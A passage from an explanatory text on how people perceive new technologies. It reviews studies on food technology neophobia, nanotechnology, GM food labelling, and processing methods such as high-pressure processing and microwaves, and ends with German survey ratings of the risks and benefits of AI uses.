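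People rate how far they agree with each statement, from 1 to 7. Nine statements express distrust, such as "It can be risky to switch to new food technologies too quickly" (quoted in *The Effect of Labelling and Visual Properties*), "New food technologies decrease the natural quality of food" (*Acceptance of Cultured Meat in Germany*), and a statement that people often overstate the benefits of new food technologies (*Effectiveness of a teaching unit on the willingness to consume insect-based food*). The other four are favourable, for instance that products made with new technologies can help people eat a balanced diet. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the scale, instructs researchers in its *Food Technology Neophobia Scale* (2009) to reverse the scores on these four, so that a 7 counts as a 1.

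Researchers commonly add up the answers to get a total between 13 and 91, as in *Legume Flour or Bran*. Someone who neither agrees nor disagrees with any statement scores 13 × 4 = 52. Answers to the four favourable statements are reversed before adding, so a 3 counts as a 5. A mildly distrustful person who answers 5 to the nine distrustful statements and 3 to the four favourable ones therefore scores 9 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 65.

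When Cox and Evans tried the finished scale on 295 people, those with higher scores were less willing to eat foods made with new technologies. Scores are also fairly stable over time. In *Reliability and predictive validity of the Food Technology Neophobia Scale*, Evans, Kermarrec and colleagues (2010) had 131 consumers complete it twice and found a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of scores. The scale does not transfer perfectly between countries. *Reliability and validity of the food technology Neophobia scale*, a Turkish study, ended up with 12 statements in three groups instead of the original 13 in four, so totals may not be comparable across countries.

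The scale is useful for finding likely early customers, and later studies of milk and juice have used it too. It is better at predicting people's reactions than at explaining them. Several of its statements are themselves about risks and benefits, so it is unsurprising that people who agree that new food technologies are risky are unwilling to eat the results. A stable tendency also cannot by itself explain a sudden change. British shoppers bought GM tomato purée in 1996, and their general attitude to new food technologies is unlikely to have been transformed by 1999. One general score also cannot explain why somebody objects to one new process and not to another. *Neophobia, Trust, and Perceived Risk in Consumer Responses to Sustainability-Relevant Food Innovations* finds that neophobic people generally respond less favourably to new foods, but that the link is much stronger for some foods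 and technologies than for others.

### How information divided opinion on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which makes materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let psychologists test the deficit model on a technology that most people had not yet formed an opinion about. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Among those who had heard at least something, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), says the natural inference from such polls is that support will grow as more people hear about nanotechnology, and calls this the "familiarity hypothesis".

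The survey already gave a reason to doubt that familiarity lowers perceived risk, because people who had heard of nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Reading about nanotechnology cannot have made them less worried about guns. More probably, people who worry little about such things also tend to read about new technology. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the study, concludes that commentators who credited familiarity had confused cause and effect.

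Kahan and colleagues tested how information affects people's views of nanotechnology. They gave about 1,500 participants only a brief definition of it. About 350 others also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in nanoparticles. Everyone then rated the balance of risk and benefit from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

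The average hardly differed, at 2.66 without the two balanced paragraphs of information and 2.65 with them. But the information had opposite effects on people with different values, which Kahan and colleagues had measured with a questionnaire. People who favoured both social hierarchy and individualism averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. People who favoured equality and communal responsibility averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The gap between the two groups was 0.08 without the information and 0.24 with it.

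These shifts of 0.16 on a four-point scale are small, and the informed group was not large once the researchers divided it by values. They also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. When they compared all hierarchical with all egalitarian participants, the divergence was significant only at the weakest level they reported. The experiment counts against the idea that facts reassure everyone, but it does not show that long use of a technology has no effect, because participants only read two paragraphs.

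*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2008) reports a second experiment, with stronger arguments and about 800 new participants. The arguments again divided people without changing the average much. This time, individualists and communitarians moved apart, but the split between hierarchical and egalitarian people was too small to distinguish from chance. Worry about other environmental dangers, such as nuclear power and global warming, predicted people's reactions better than either measure of values. It seems safer to conclude that people judge a new technology by their existing worries than that a few cultural types explain the disagreement.

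In the second stage, another 800 people read the same arguments, now attributed to fictional policy experts. A photograph and a list of books suggested each expert's values. Readers' usual positions on nanotechnology reversed when an expert who shared their values argued for the side they would normally resist and an expert with opposing values argued for the other side. The split disappeared when the experts' values had no consistent connection with their positions.

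Readers perceived a different risk when only the messenger changed. This helps answer the question that surveys about trust left open. Trust can influence perceived risk and is not only another expression of an attitude, at least when people have no firm opinion to begin with. The effect is less certain for GM food, on which many people already have firm opinions. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (Mallinson, 2018) found that white men were the least anxious about GM food and older vegetarian women the most, and concluded that argument about risks and benefits alone was unlikely to change people's views.

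### Opposition after Vermont labelled GM food

Many scientific organisations, including the AAAS, opposed compulsory labels on GM food. Critics feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning. Supporters replied that it would give people a sense of control and make them trust the food more. Vermont's labelling law provided a test of both predictions when it came into force on 1 July 2016. The label only had to state that the food was wholly or partly "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law replaced Vermont's before the end of the month, but labelled packets stayed on the shelves for much longer.

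*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 5, for opposition in Vermont and concern elsewhere. Higher scores mean more opposition or concern.

| Survey | Vermont, opposition | Rest of the US, concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
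| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the rest of the country to estimate what would have happened in Vermont without labels. The average opposition score was 0.625 points higher in Vermont than elsewhere before the labels and 0.344 points higher afterwards. By this estimate, the labels reduced opposition by 0.281 points, or about 7% of Vermont's earlier score.

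Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure is much larger, a 19% reduction. It comes from a version of the model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, so this version compares the later scores with the level opposition would have reached if the rise had continued. The estimated effect is 0.594 points, or 19% of the score the model predicts for Vermont after labelling. With only three surveys before the labels and two after, it is hard to know whether the rise would have continued.

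The two sets of surveys also used different methods and questions. Interviewers telephoned people in Vermont and asked whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply. People elsewhere answered online and said how concerned they were that GM food would be a health hazard over the next two weeks. Subtracting the change in one set of answers from the change in the other removes any constant difference between the questions, but news about GM food could still affect the answers to one question more than the other.

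In the table, opposition in Vermont was almost the same in March 2017 as in March 2014. Much of the apparent fall in opposition depends on an unusually high score just before the labels were introduced and an unusually low one just after. The labels do not seem to have frightened people, although critics had predicted they would. It is doubtful that they made people like GM food more.

If the labels did help, nobody knows why. Kolodinsky and Lusk think a sense of control is one possible reason, which would fit what happened with microwave ovens. Lusk also suggested, in a Purdue University announcement written by Wallheimer, that shoppers may have seen the label on brands they already trusted and decided that the ingredients must be all right. In that case, their trust in the brand would have reassured them, and the same label on an unknown product might not have.

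Labels may also change what people buy less than either side expects. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students who believed GM food was dangerous and noticed the label still chose labelled products. They reported their choices in a study rather than buying food in a shop, so this is weak evidence about sales. A US national standard, which took effect in 2020 and became compulsory in 2022, requires companies to disclose GM ingredients, though they can do so with a code for shoppers to scan. The standard also introduced the word "bioengineered", which *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025) describes as an attempt to reduce confusion.

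### Opponents who reject the trade-off

In every explanation so far, people weigh risk against benefit, even if their feelings distort both. Scott et al. suspected that many opponents of GM food don't weigh them at all. They recruited 1,022 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks.

Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and then whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott et al. left out 56 people who did not oppose it but wanted it prohibited. Of the remaining 803, 64% were opposed. Scott et al. classed 71% of these opponents as absolutists because they wanted it prohibited whatever the consequences. In the trade-off model, an absolutist would have a very low constant a and give no weight to B or R, so no evidence about either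 could change their evaluation.

The absolutists also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. Their disgust averaged 5.48 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.42 among other opponents and 2.62 among supporters. For comparison, Scott et al. also asked about fishing that kills dolphins, which even more people absolutely opposed. On that issue, anger distinguished absolutists from other opponents, but disgust did not.

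Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and rejected the main conclusion. They reasoned that if absolutists ignored consequences, the harm they saw in GM food should not predict how strictly they wanted to regulate it. But perceived risk was the best predictor among absolutists, with a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.41 among other opponents. Disgust had a weight of 0.08 among absolutists, too small to distinguish from zero.

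Gray and Schein also objected to the question itself. Most people would agree that child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits, but they would say so because they cannot imagine a version that does not harm children. Someone who believes that GM food causes cancer may give the same answer about GM food because they cannot imagine it without that harm.

This is a good objection to taking the 71% literally, but the reanalysis does not prove that absolutists reason from harm. People may rate GM food as dangerous because they find it repulsive, as the affect heuristic would predict, in which case perceived risk would predict their views without causing them. The original team, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, rejected the critique in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty* (2016).

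There are other reasons to think 71% is too high for GM crops. The question covered plants and animals together, and Frewer and colleagues found that people object more to GM animals. Many absolutists probably eat GM maize and soya, knowingly or not.

In a pilot study, Scott et al. tested whether arguments for GM food could reduce absolute opposition to it. They asked 355 people recruited online to rate ten arguments, including that GM food could prevent blindness and help to end hunger. Some rated the arguments before answering the questions about prohibition, and the others afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who rated the arguments first and 35% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few participants, though, the pilot could have missed a modest effect.

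Later surveys found absolutists in Europe too. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples and found that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones would prohibit GM food regardless of risks and benefits. These opponents were also less willing to eat it and more willing to campaign against it, so their answers don't seem to be merely careless. The results are hard to square with Frewer and colleagues' finding that moral concerns were higher in North America and Asia than in Europe, though voicing a moral concern may not be the same as refusing any trade-off.

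In a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported that opposition responds to arguments that address the moral objection. If so, someone who thinks GM crops violate nature is more likely to reconsider after a discussion of what counts as natural than after reading another safety study.

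## Pasteurisation, microwaves and high pressure compared, 2009 to 2024

Someone who refuses GM food may object to genetic modification in particular or may distrust all processed food. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking the same people about several ways of treating food. Since at least 2009 they have compared high-pressure processing (HPP) and other new methods in this way, often with pasteurisation as the standard.

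In most of these comparisons, people rate microwaves well below HPP, even though they know microwaves and many of them don't know HPP. A Norwegian ranking reverses the order. Familiarity may still explain part of the pattern, as may the names of the methods, a preference for natural food, and the product that people would otherwise buy.

### Ratings from shoppers, organic buyers and professionals

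Guzik and colleagues asked their 405 shoppers about eight methods. These included sterilisation, which heats food above 100 °C, and modified-atmosphere packaging, which changes the mixture of gases around the food. Sterilisation came second to pasteurisation, with an average of 4.31 out of 7, and irradiation came last with 1.98.

The average for HPP was 4.05, almost exactly the neutral midpoint of the seven-point scale, but shoppers evidently disagreed a great deal about the method, which many of them knew only by name. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, was 1.79. It would have been 0 if everyone had chosen 4, and 2 if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points.

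Kilic, Cubero Dudinskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Are They Careful Enough?*, gave participants more information. They recruited 130 buyers of organic food through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Only 15 bought mostly organic food. Participants read a definition of "careful processing" as processing that preserves taste and nutrients with few additives, protects the health of consumers and workers, and limits harm to the environment. They then watched a three-minute cartoon that explained eight processing methods without discussing their benefits or risks, and rated how careful each method was from 0 to 100.

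One of the eight was pulsed electric fields, a treatment that kills microbes by opening their cells with electricity, at lower temperatures than pasteurisation. Kilic and colleagues showed some participants the rating scale in red, yellow and green and others in shades of blue, but the colours made no significant difference.

Richter, Kampermann and colleagues (2021), in *Results of an Organic Market and Stakeholder Survey*, put a similar question to 310 people who work in or with the organic food trade, such as food processors, researchers and inspectors. The respondents rated how suitable each method was for making organic food last longer, from 1 (absolutely unsuitable) to 7 (totally suitable). They could look up unfamiliar methods in a glossary.

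The table compares the three sets of answers. Kilic and colleagues' figures show how many points a method scored above or below pasteurisation. They are ranges because the two colour schemes gave slightly different results.

| Method | Guzik and colleagues: attitude, 1 to 7 | Richter and colleagues: suitability for organic food, 1 to 7 | Kilic and colleagues: carefulness, points above or below pasteurisation |
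|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteurisation | 4.98 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Sterilisation | 4.31 | 3.6 | – |
| High-pressure processing | 4.05 | 3.1 | −4.8 to +0.6 |
| Modified-atmosphere packaging | 3.67 | – | −1.2 to +1.5 |
| Ultra-high temperature | – | 3.2 | −6.9 to −2.8 |
| Pulsed electric fields | – | 2.4 | −11.6 to −9.7 |
| Microwaves | 2.61 | 2.4 | −21.7 to −15.9 |
| Radio waves | 2.40 | – | – |
| Preservatives | 2.24 | – | – |
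| Irradiation | 1.98 | 1.6 | – |

All three groups rated HPP above microwaves, but the gap between HPP and pasteurisation varied. It was 0.9 points among Guzik's shoppers and 2.3 among the professionals. Kilic and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but they had too few participants to show that people thought them equally careful. The standard error was about 4.2 points, so in the blue scheme HPP's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points below pasteurisation's to 4 points above it.

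The low score for microwaves is harder to dismiss, because it was at least 15 points below the score for pasteurisation in both colour schemes. It is also surprising, given the definition that participants had just read. Microwaves preserve vitamins and, according to Guzik and colleagues, use less energy and water than conventional heating. Someone who knew this and applied the definition might well have given microwaves a high score. The cartoon did not mention these advantages, so participants probably relied on what they already thought of microwaves.

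The professionals were asked about organic food. Koch (2020), in *Consumer attitudes towards processed organic food*, notes that European organic regulations prohibited ionising radiation, so the score of 1.6 for irradiation partly reflects the law. A ban does not explain why the professionals thought HPP much less suitable than pasteurisation. Richter and colleagues suggest that even people in the trade do not understand the effects of the newer methods well.

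### The Norwegian ranking and the case for familiarity

In an opinion article for Science Norway, *The food processing technologies we fear the most*, the consumer researcher Themis Altintzoglou describes how consumers ranked six newer methods. They accepted microwaves most readily, followed by high pressure, and were undecided about ultrasound. They rejected ultraviolet light, pulsed electric fields and plasma-activated water, a laboratory method that uses electrically charged gas. Altintzoglou thinks they ranked the methods in order of familiarity.

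The article does not name the study behind the ranking or say how many people took part. The most likely source is *Consumer reactions to communication about innovative processing technologies in iNOBox* (Altintzoglou and Heide, 2020), published by the Norwegian institute Nofima. *New processing can make food more sustainable*, also from Nofima, describes iNOBox as a project on the same six methods. Altintzoglou and Heide concluded that Norwegians knew little about the new methods and were sceptical when they heard of them, but that describing benefits such as convenience could make the methods more acceptable.

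The Norwegian ranking does not fully match familiarity either. Most people know ultraviolet light from sunshine and sunbeds, and far fewer have heard of high-pressure processing, yet consumers accepted high pressure and rejected ultraviolet light. The ranking also varies between studies. *European Consumers' Perceptions and Attitudes towards Non-Thermally Processed Fruit and Vegetable Products* reports that some of its 94 focus group participants found light-based methods easier to understand and more acceptable than other methods.

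Microwaves may have ranked high in Norway partly because the list left out pasteurisation but included plasma-activated water, next to which a microwave seems ordinary. This cannot be the whole explanation, because HPP was on the same list and beat microwaves in the three other surveys. Convenience was also among the benefits that Norwegian consumers wanted most, and those who had it in mind may have thought of the microwave oven first. The Norwegian ranking is a good reason not to assume that microwaves always rank low, but the three surveys that disagree with it deserve more weight because they report their samples and questions.

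The evidence that long habit matters is stronger. Dairies can "ultrapasteurise" milk by heating it far above the usual pasteurisation temperature, which makes it last longer but gives it a cooked taste. *Geospatial Fluid Milk Processing Preferences* (2022) reports that ultrapasteurised milk makes up less than 10% of the milk sold for drinking in the United States and Britain, but more than 80% in France, Spain and Portugal. The heat treatment is essentially the same everywhere, so its risks and benefits cannot explain the difference. People may buy the milk they grew up with, although what shops stock also influences that habit.

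Hüppe and Zander also found signs of habit in their discussion groups. Older participants tended to prefer unhomogenised milk, in which the cream rises to the top, partly because they remembered it from childhood. Participants accepted pasteurised organic milk as a long-established product, and some considered it the freshest and most natural milk available.

Few people are used to eating food that a factory has preserved with microwaves. They know microwaves from the oven at home, which has a mixed reputation. Guzik and colleagues cite interviews in which people said that microwaves "zap" the nutrients out of food, and in which older people in particular considered microwave cooking lazy. Someone who holds these views may still warm up leftovers every day. Familiarity with a method can therefore give people reasons to dislike it that they would not have if it were new to them.

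Shoppers with the least education rated most methods lower than other shoppers did, but not pasteurisation. Guzik and colleagues think these shoppers rely more on what they are used to, while educated shoppers know more about new methods. But the researchers did not test what shoppers knew, and people who differ in education usually differ in other ways too. Shoppers in the countryside gave ratings about 0.4 points lower than those in large cities.

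### Ham preserved with "dielectric heating"

If the word "microwave" puts people off, a different word for the same process might help. Guzik and colleagues tested this by showing each shopper the photograph of ham four times, in random order, each time with a different description of the same treatment. The ham was said to have been preserved with microwaves, with an electromagnetic wave, with an electromagnetic wave 32.76 cm long, or with dielectric heating. (A dielectric is a material that conducts electricity poorly, and microwaves heat food because food behaves like one.) Shoppers then rated their interest in buying the ham from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely yes").

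"Dielectric heating" averaged 2.99, 0.36 points more than "microwave". The other two names did no better or worse than "microwave". Few shoppers can have known what dielectric heating was, which counts against the idea that people simply prefer the familiar. Guzik and colleagues suggest that the name did better because it was the only one that did not mention waves, or because it reminded people of cooking on an electric stove.

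The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with the best name, the average shopper did not want the ham. The attitude ratings for pasteurisation and microwaves were 2.37 points apart. The new name would close about 15% of that gap if ratings of attitude and of interest in buying were interchangeable, which they are not quite.

The test also had no version of the photograph that said the ham was pasteurised, and none that left out the method. Some shoppers may have given low ratings because they were vegetarians or disliked the look of the ham. The experiment can therefore show that one name is better than another, but not how much mentioning microwaves reduced people's interest.

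Other studies suggest that people infer a lot from names. *Consumer perception of the use of high-pressure processing and pulsed electric field* (Nielsen, Sonne and colleagues, 2009) compared two methods that were new to most consumers. According to Hüppe and Zander, people viewed high pressure more favourably than pulsed electric fields because the word "electric" made them uneasy. An American survey described in yumda's *How well do consumers understand their dairy purchases?* found that only 24% of consumers were familiar with microfiltered milk and none remembered seeing the term on a label, yet 20% had a negative opinion of it. By contrast, people in a study that Guzik and colleagues cite liked the idea of "cold-pressed" juice, although they did not know how producers made it.

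These reactions may not be only about words. Kilic's participants gave microwaves and pulsed electric fields the lowest scores even after watching an explanation of each method. Either three minutes of explanation were too few to change the impression the names had given, or people disliked what the names stood for. The methods do use electricity and radiation, so people who worry about these are not simply misunderstanding the names.

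A producer who chooses a more pleasant name also risks annoying customers. Hüppe and Zander's participants discussed a milk sold in Germany as "fresh milk – longer lasting", which dairies filter and heat so that it keeps for up to 21 days. Many liked the milk but objected to the word "fresh". They expected organic producers in particular to be open about processing. Shoppers who discovered that dielectric heating meant microwaves might react similarly, but the ham experiment could not test this because nobody told its participants what the term meant.

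### Pressure, waves and naturalness

Hüppe and Zander think people often judge a process by how natural it leaves the food. Their participants wanted few ingredients and few processing steps, and minded physical treatment less than additives. Homogenisation forces milk through a nozzle at high pressure. Most participants thought this acceptable for organic milk because it added nothing, and one said that "when pressed through a machine it is still organic milk."

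The same reasoning would favour HPP, which puts food under high pressure without adding anything or cooking it, and would explain the low rating for preservatives. In the German and Swiss survey that accompanied the discussion groups, people described careful processing in similar terms. *Careful, Gentle, Minimal*, by Zander, Hüppe and colleagues, reports that respondents wanted to keep the food's taste, nutrients and original character. Few mentioned the environment, and a fairly large share had no idea what the term meant.

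Naturalness does not easily explain some of the other ratings, though. Shoppers rated microwaves and irradiation very low, although neither adds any substance to food. Pasteurisation heats milk enough to destroy some of its vitamins, yet they rated it highest. If people judged naturalness by how much a process changes the food, they would not rank the methods in this order.

An earlier study by Asioli and others, described by Hüppe and Zander, compared organic strawberries dried with hot air and with microwaves. Microwave drying used less energy and preserved more of the nutrients and flavour, but consumers who cared about natural and environmentally friendly food preferred air drying and thought it more natural. Perhaps they did not know of these advantages. They may also have been using "natural" to mean "traditional", in which case perceived naturalness partly reflects how long people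 have been used to a method.

People may also use "natural" to mean "good". If the affect heuristic is right, disliking a technology may lead people to call it both unnatural and risky. To test whether naturalness has its own influence, researchers would have to vary how natural a process seemed without changing how familiar or appealing it was. None of the surveys in the table did this.

People also seem to disagree about what is natural. One 21-year-old Dutch woman in the European focus groups thought washing was the least bad treatment for fruit and vegetables and an edible coating the worst, because "you literally put it in your mouth". Kilic's participants rated edible coatings about as careful as pasteurisation, though they were rating them for organic food in general and had been given an explanation first.

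### Fresh juice, pasteurised juice and high-pressure juice

Hüppe and Zander's groups discussed high-pressure processing (HPP) for orange juice. According to a short text they were given, fresh juice keeps for up to seven days in the refrigerator. Juice treated at 6,000 bar keeps its vitamins and lasts 21 days, while pasteurised juice lasts for months at room temperature but has fewer vitamins and less aroma, according to the same text.

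Most participants had never heard of HPP, and they were generally very positive about it. The high pressure did not worry them. One said that longer-lasting juice without any loss of vitamins would be "perfect". They had more doubts about the energy the process might use and the plastic it requires, and another participant questioned using "a PET bottle for organic juice".

Consumers liked fresh juice best. People who thought of high-pressure juice as a substitute for pasteurised juice believed it tasted better and had more vitamins, and clearly preferred it. People who compared it with fresh juice valued its longer shelf life, but some thought it less natural and less carefully made. Hüppe and Zander found the same pattern in earlier research, where consumers considered high-pressure juice more natural than pasteurised juice but less natural than fresh or cold-pressed juice.

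The trade-off model can represent this if we compare two evaluations. Suppose Anna, the hypothetical shopper with a benefit weight of 0.7 and a risk weight of 0.5, rates high-pressure juice 7 for benefit and 3 for risk. Her evaluation is 0.7 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.4. Suppose she also rates pasteurised juice 5 and 2, which gives 2.5, and fresh juice 9 and 4, which gives 4.3. She would choose high-pressure juice over pasteurised juice, but fresh juice over high-pressure juice. A researcher who offered her only one of these choices could conclude that she accepts HPP or that she rejects it, depending on which choice it was.

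How people plan to use the food also matters. Meier and Stolz, in *Consumer preferences for milk are very heterogeneous*, divided German and Swiss consumers into four groups. Those who wanted convenience accepted the most processing, and committed buyers of organic milk accepted the least. The other two groups, who cared most about quality or origin, seemed to choose more or less processed milk depending on how they would use it. Someone may want fresh milk for drinking and long-life milk for baking, so a single question about attitudes to heat treatment would not capture their views.

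Hüppe and Zander tried to make the text for their discussion groups objective, but it gave high-pressure juice two advantages over pasteurised juice and mentioned only one advantage of heat, shelf life. The groups were therefore not a neutral test of HPP. Their warm reception shows that people can like the method after hearing its benefits, but not how they would react to the words "high-pressure processed" on a bottle. Discussions with 84 organic shoppers also cannot show how common any opinion is.

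### The German and Swiss survey on milk

The same European project, ProOrg, therefore surveyed a larger group about milk, with 600 people in Germany and 687 in Switzerland. Koch writes that the researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and gave both groups technical information about three ways of processing milk. One group also read how each method affected the milk's nutrients, vitamins and taste. According to ProOrg's *Code of Practice for organic food processing*, the main question asked people to name their favourite method.

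This is a better test than the discussion groups because participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have differed only in what they read. In their final report on the project, *Erarbeitung eines Code of Practice (CoP) für die ökologische Lebensmittelverarbeitung (ProOrg)*, Hüppe and Zander (2021) conclude that information about shelf life, taste and nutrients can clearly shift preferences towards a new method of processing milk.

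Schmid, Stolz and colleagues (2025) report in *Market structures of organic dairy farming and consumer attitudes towards organic milk* that when organic consumers learned about different processing methods, they preferred high-pressure milk to pasteurised milk and liked microfiltered milk least. Koch and Stolz worked on both ProOrg and this chapter, so the chapter may draw on the same survey and should not count as independent confirmation.

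This is the most striking result for HPP, since it beat a process that Europeans have trusted for generations. It fits the conclusion of an older review, *Consumer acceptance of high-pressure processing and pulsed-electric field*, that people accept such methods when they see a specific benefit in the product. It also fits the finding that people liked GM food better when they would personally benefit from it.

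But the choice was hypothetical. Because of the European restriction on pressure-treated drinking milk, respondents had probably never seen any in a shop. The additional information covered nutrients and taste. A full comparison would also mention that pressure is less effective than pasteurisation against some bacteria in milk. People who prefer high-pressure milk for its vitamins might change their minds if they learned this.

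The result also differs from what the trade expects. Richter and colleagues found that 68% of their professionals, and 79% of the food processors among them, thought most organic consumers would prefer pasteurised orange juice to high-pressure juice. The professionals may be right about customers who see only a label, and the ProOrg researchers may be right about customers who know the benefits. But if processors expect customers to reject high-pressure juice, they have little reason to introduce the method or explain it, and most customers will never learn its benefits.

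### Stated preferences and the milk people buy

Nearly all this evidence is self-reported, and what people say about milk does not always match what they buy. According to the Austrian food safety agency AGES, more than 62% of Austrians say they prefer milk that is pasteurised only briefly. Most of them buy milk that dairies have heated more strongly, filtered or centrifuged to make it last longer.

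Convenience is the obvious reason. Hüppe and Zander's participants often wanted both freshness and a long shelf life, and some who used little milk bought the longer-lasting kind to avoid throwing it away. But some Austrians may think they are buying the milk they prefer, just as some American shoppers may have believed their eggs were cage-free. In either case, people's rating of a process is a weak guide to sales when another quality of the product matters more to them in the shop.

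The samples add to the uncertainty. Most of the research on HPP in this section concerns organic food, and organic buyers tend to be more sceptical of new technologies than other shoppers. The general public might therefore accept HPP even more readily. But organic buyers also care a good deal about vitamins and freshness, HPP's main advantages, and shoppers who look mostly at price might see no reason to choose it. Guzik's survey covered a wider range of shoppers, but it was not representative either.

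Sales of high-pressure juice would not by themselves show that consumers accept the process. Altintzoglou notes that people already drink such juice regularly, but that companies usually do not disclose their use of the new methods because they fear how consumers will react. Many customers may therefore have accepted the taste and the price without knowing about the process. Some producers have advertised juice as "HPP free", so they must believe that at least a few customers want to avoid high-pressure processing.

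More disclosure would make purchases easier to interpret. In Richter's survey, 60% of professionals agreed that producers should name the processing technology on the packaging, but only 36% wanted it prominently on the front, and among processors only 27% did. A shop could learn more by selling clearly labelled high-pressure juice beside pasteurised and fresh juice for several months. It could then describe the benefits on the bottles in some weeks but not in others, to see whether paying customers are as enthusiastic as the discussion groups were.

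## How people rate the risks and benefits of AI

How people rate "AI" depends heavily on which use they have in mind. The same person may welcome it for diagnosing illnesses and fear it for picking out military targets. This makes AI harder to ask about than high-pressure processing, which a researcher can describe in a sentence.

Brauner and colleagues summarise several of the first large surveys, from the years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In a British survey that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, only about half of the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Kelley and others surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries for a paper published in 2021. Americans, Canadians and Australians were mostly worried about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. In a 2020 study by Araujo and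 others, people's answers depended heavily on the question. They had mixed opinions about whether automated decisions were fair or useful to society, but for some specific decisions they rated AI as highly as human experts or higher.

### Seventy-one statements about the next ten years

Brauner and colleagues surveyed people in Germany using 71 statements about specific uses and effects of AI. The statements ranged from modest ("supports me as a helper in my tasks") to extreme ("destroys humanity"). Respondents matched the population in age, gender and education, and each saw 15 statements drawn at random.

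Respondents rated each statement on four six-point scales, from "will not happen" to "will happen", "low-risk" to "high-risk", "useful" to "useless", and "positive" to "negative". The last scale measured valence. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100, with 0 as the neutral point. They dropped a fifth scale, on harm to society, because its correlation with perceived risk was 0.93.

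The average rating across the 71 statements was +12.7 for likelihood, +34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for valence. Respondents expected much of what the statements described to happen, thought it risky and on the whole disliked it. Only 16 statements had a positive average valence. These averages depend on the list of statements, which included crime, war and loneliness. A list with more medical uses would have made Germans appear more positive about AI.

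Of the statements they rated, respondents were most positive about AI improving people's health (+23.8) and talking to old people in care (+18.1). They were most negative about criminals misusing AI (−66.1). How likely they thought a development was had almost no correlation with how positive they were about it (0.05). For example, they rated self-driving cars the most likely development but were close to neutral about them.

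Statements that seemed riskier tended to seem less useful (a correlation of −0.52), but there were exceptions. Respondents thought AI surveillance in public places would be risky (+45.8) but slightly useful (+4.1), and AI art would be fairly safe (−11.2) but useless (−37.6).

### The trade-off as an equation

Brauner and colleagues fitted the trade-off model to the average ratings of the 71 statements, with one extra term:

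V = 0.012 − 0.490·R + 0.672·B + 0.138·R·B

The equation uses the ratings as fractions, so +34.7 becomes 0.347. The extra term lets the effect of risk depend on benefit, but its estimated weight is too small to distinguish from zero. Without that term, the weights are 0.504 for risk and 0.710 for benefit, so about 7 points of extra benefit offset 10 points of extra risk.

For a statement with average risk and average benefit, the equation gives:

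V = 0.012 − 0.490 × 0.347 + 0.672 × (−0.052) + 0.138 × 0.347 × (−0.052) = −0.195

The observed average was −0.197. Comparing the prediction with it is a weak test, because regression fits the weights so that predictions are right on average. The calculation is more useful for showing why the average is negative, since risk lowers it by 0.170 and low benefit by only 0.035. Benefit has the larger weight, as Brauner and colleagues emphasise, but risk lowered the average more because respondents rated the average statement as clearly risky and only slightly useless.

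Individual statements are a better test. For self-driving cars, with a risk of 0.361 and a benefit of 0.223, the equation gives:

V = 0.012 − 0.490 × 0.361 + 0.672 × 0.223 + 0.138 × 0.361 × 0.223 = −0.004

That is −0.4 on the original scale, compared with an observed valence of +3.6. The table repeats the calculation for six other statements.

| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Predicted valence | Observed valence |
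|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 5.2 | 31.1 | 19.8 | 23.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| creates valuable works of art | −11.2 | −37.6 | −18.0 | −16.0 |
| destroys many jobs | 48.7 | −13.6 | −32.7 | −33.5 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 64.6 | −26.0 | −50.2 | −43.3 |
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −27.0 | −53.0 | −66.1 |

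Five of the seven predictions are within about four points. The largest error is for misuse by criminals, which people disliked even more than its risk and uselessness would suggest. They may have been condemning the criminals as well as rating the technology.

### Why 96% is less impressive than it sounds

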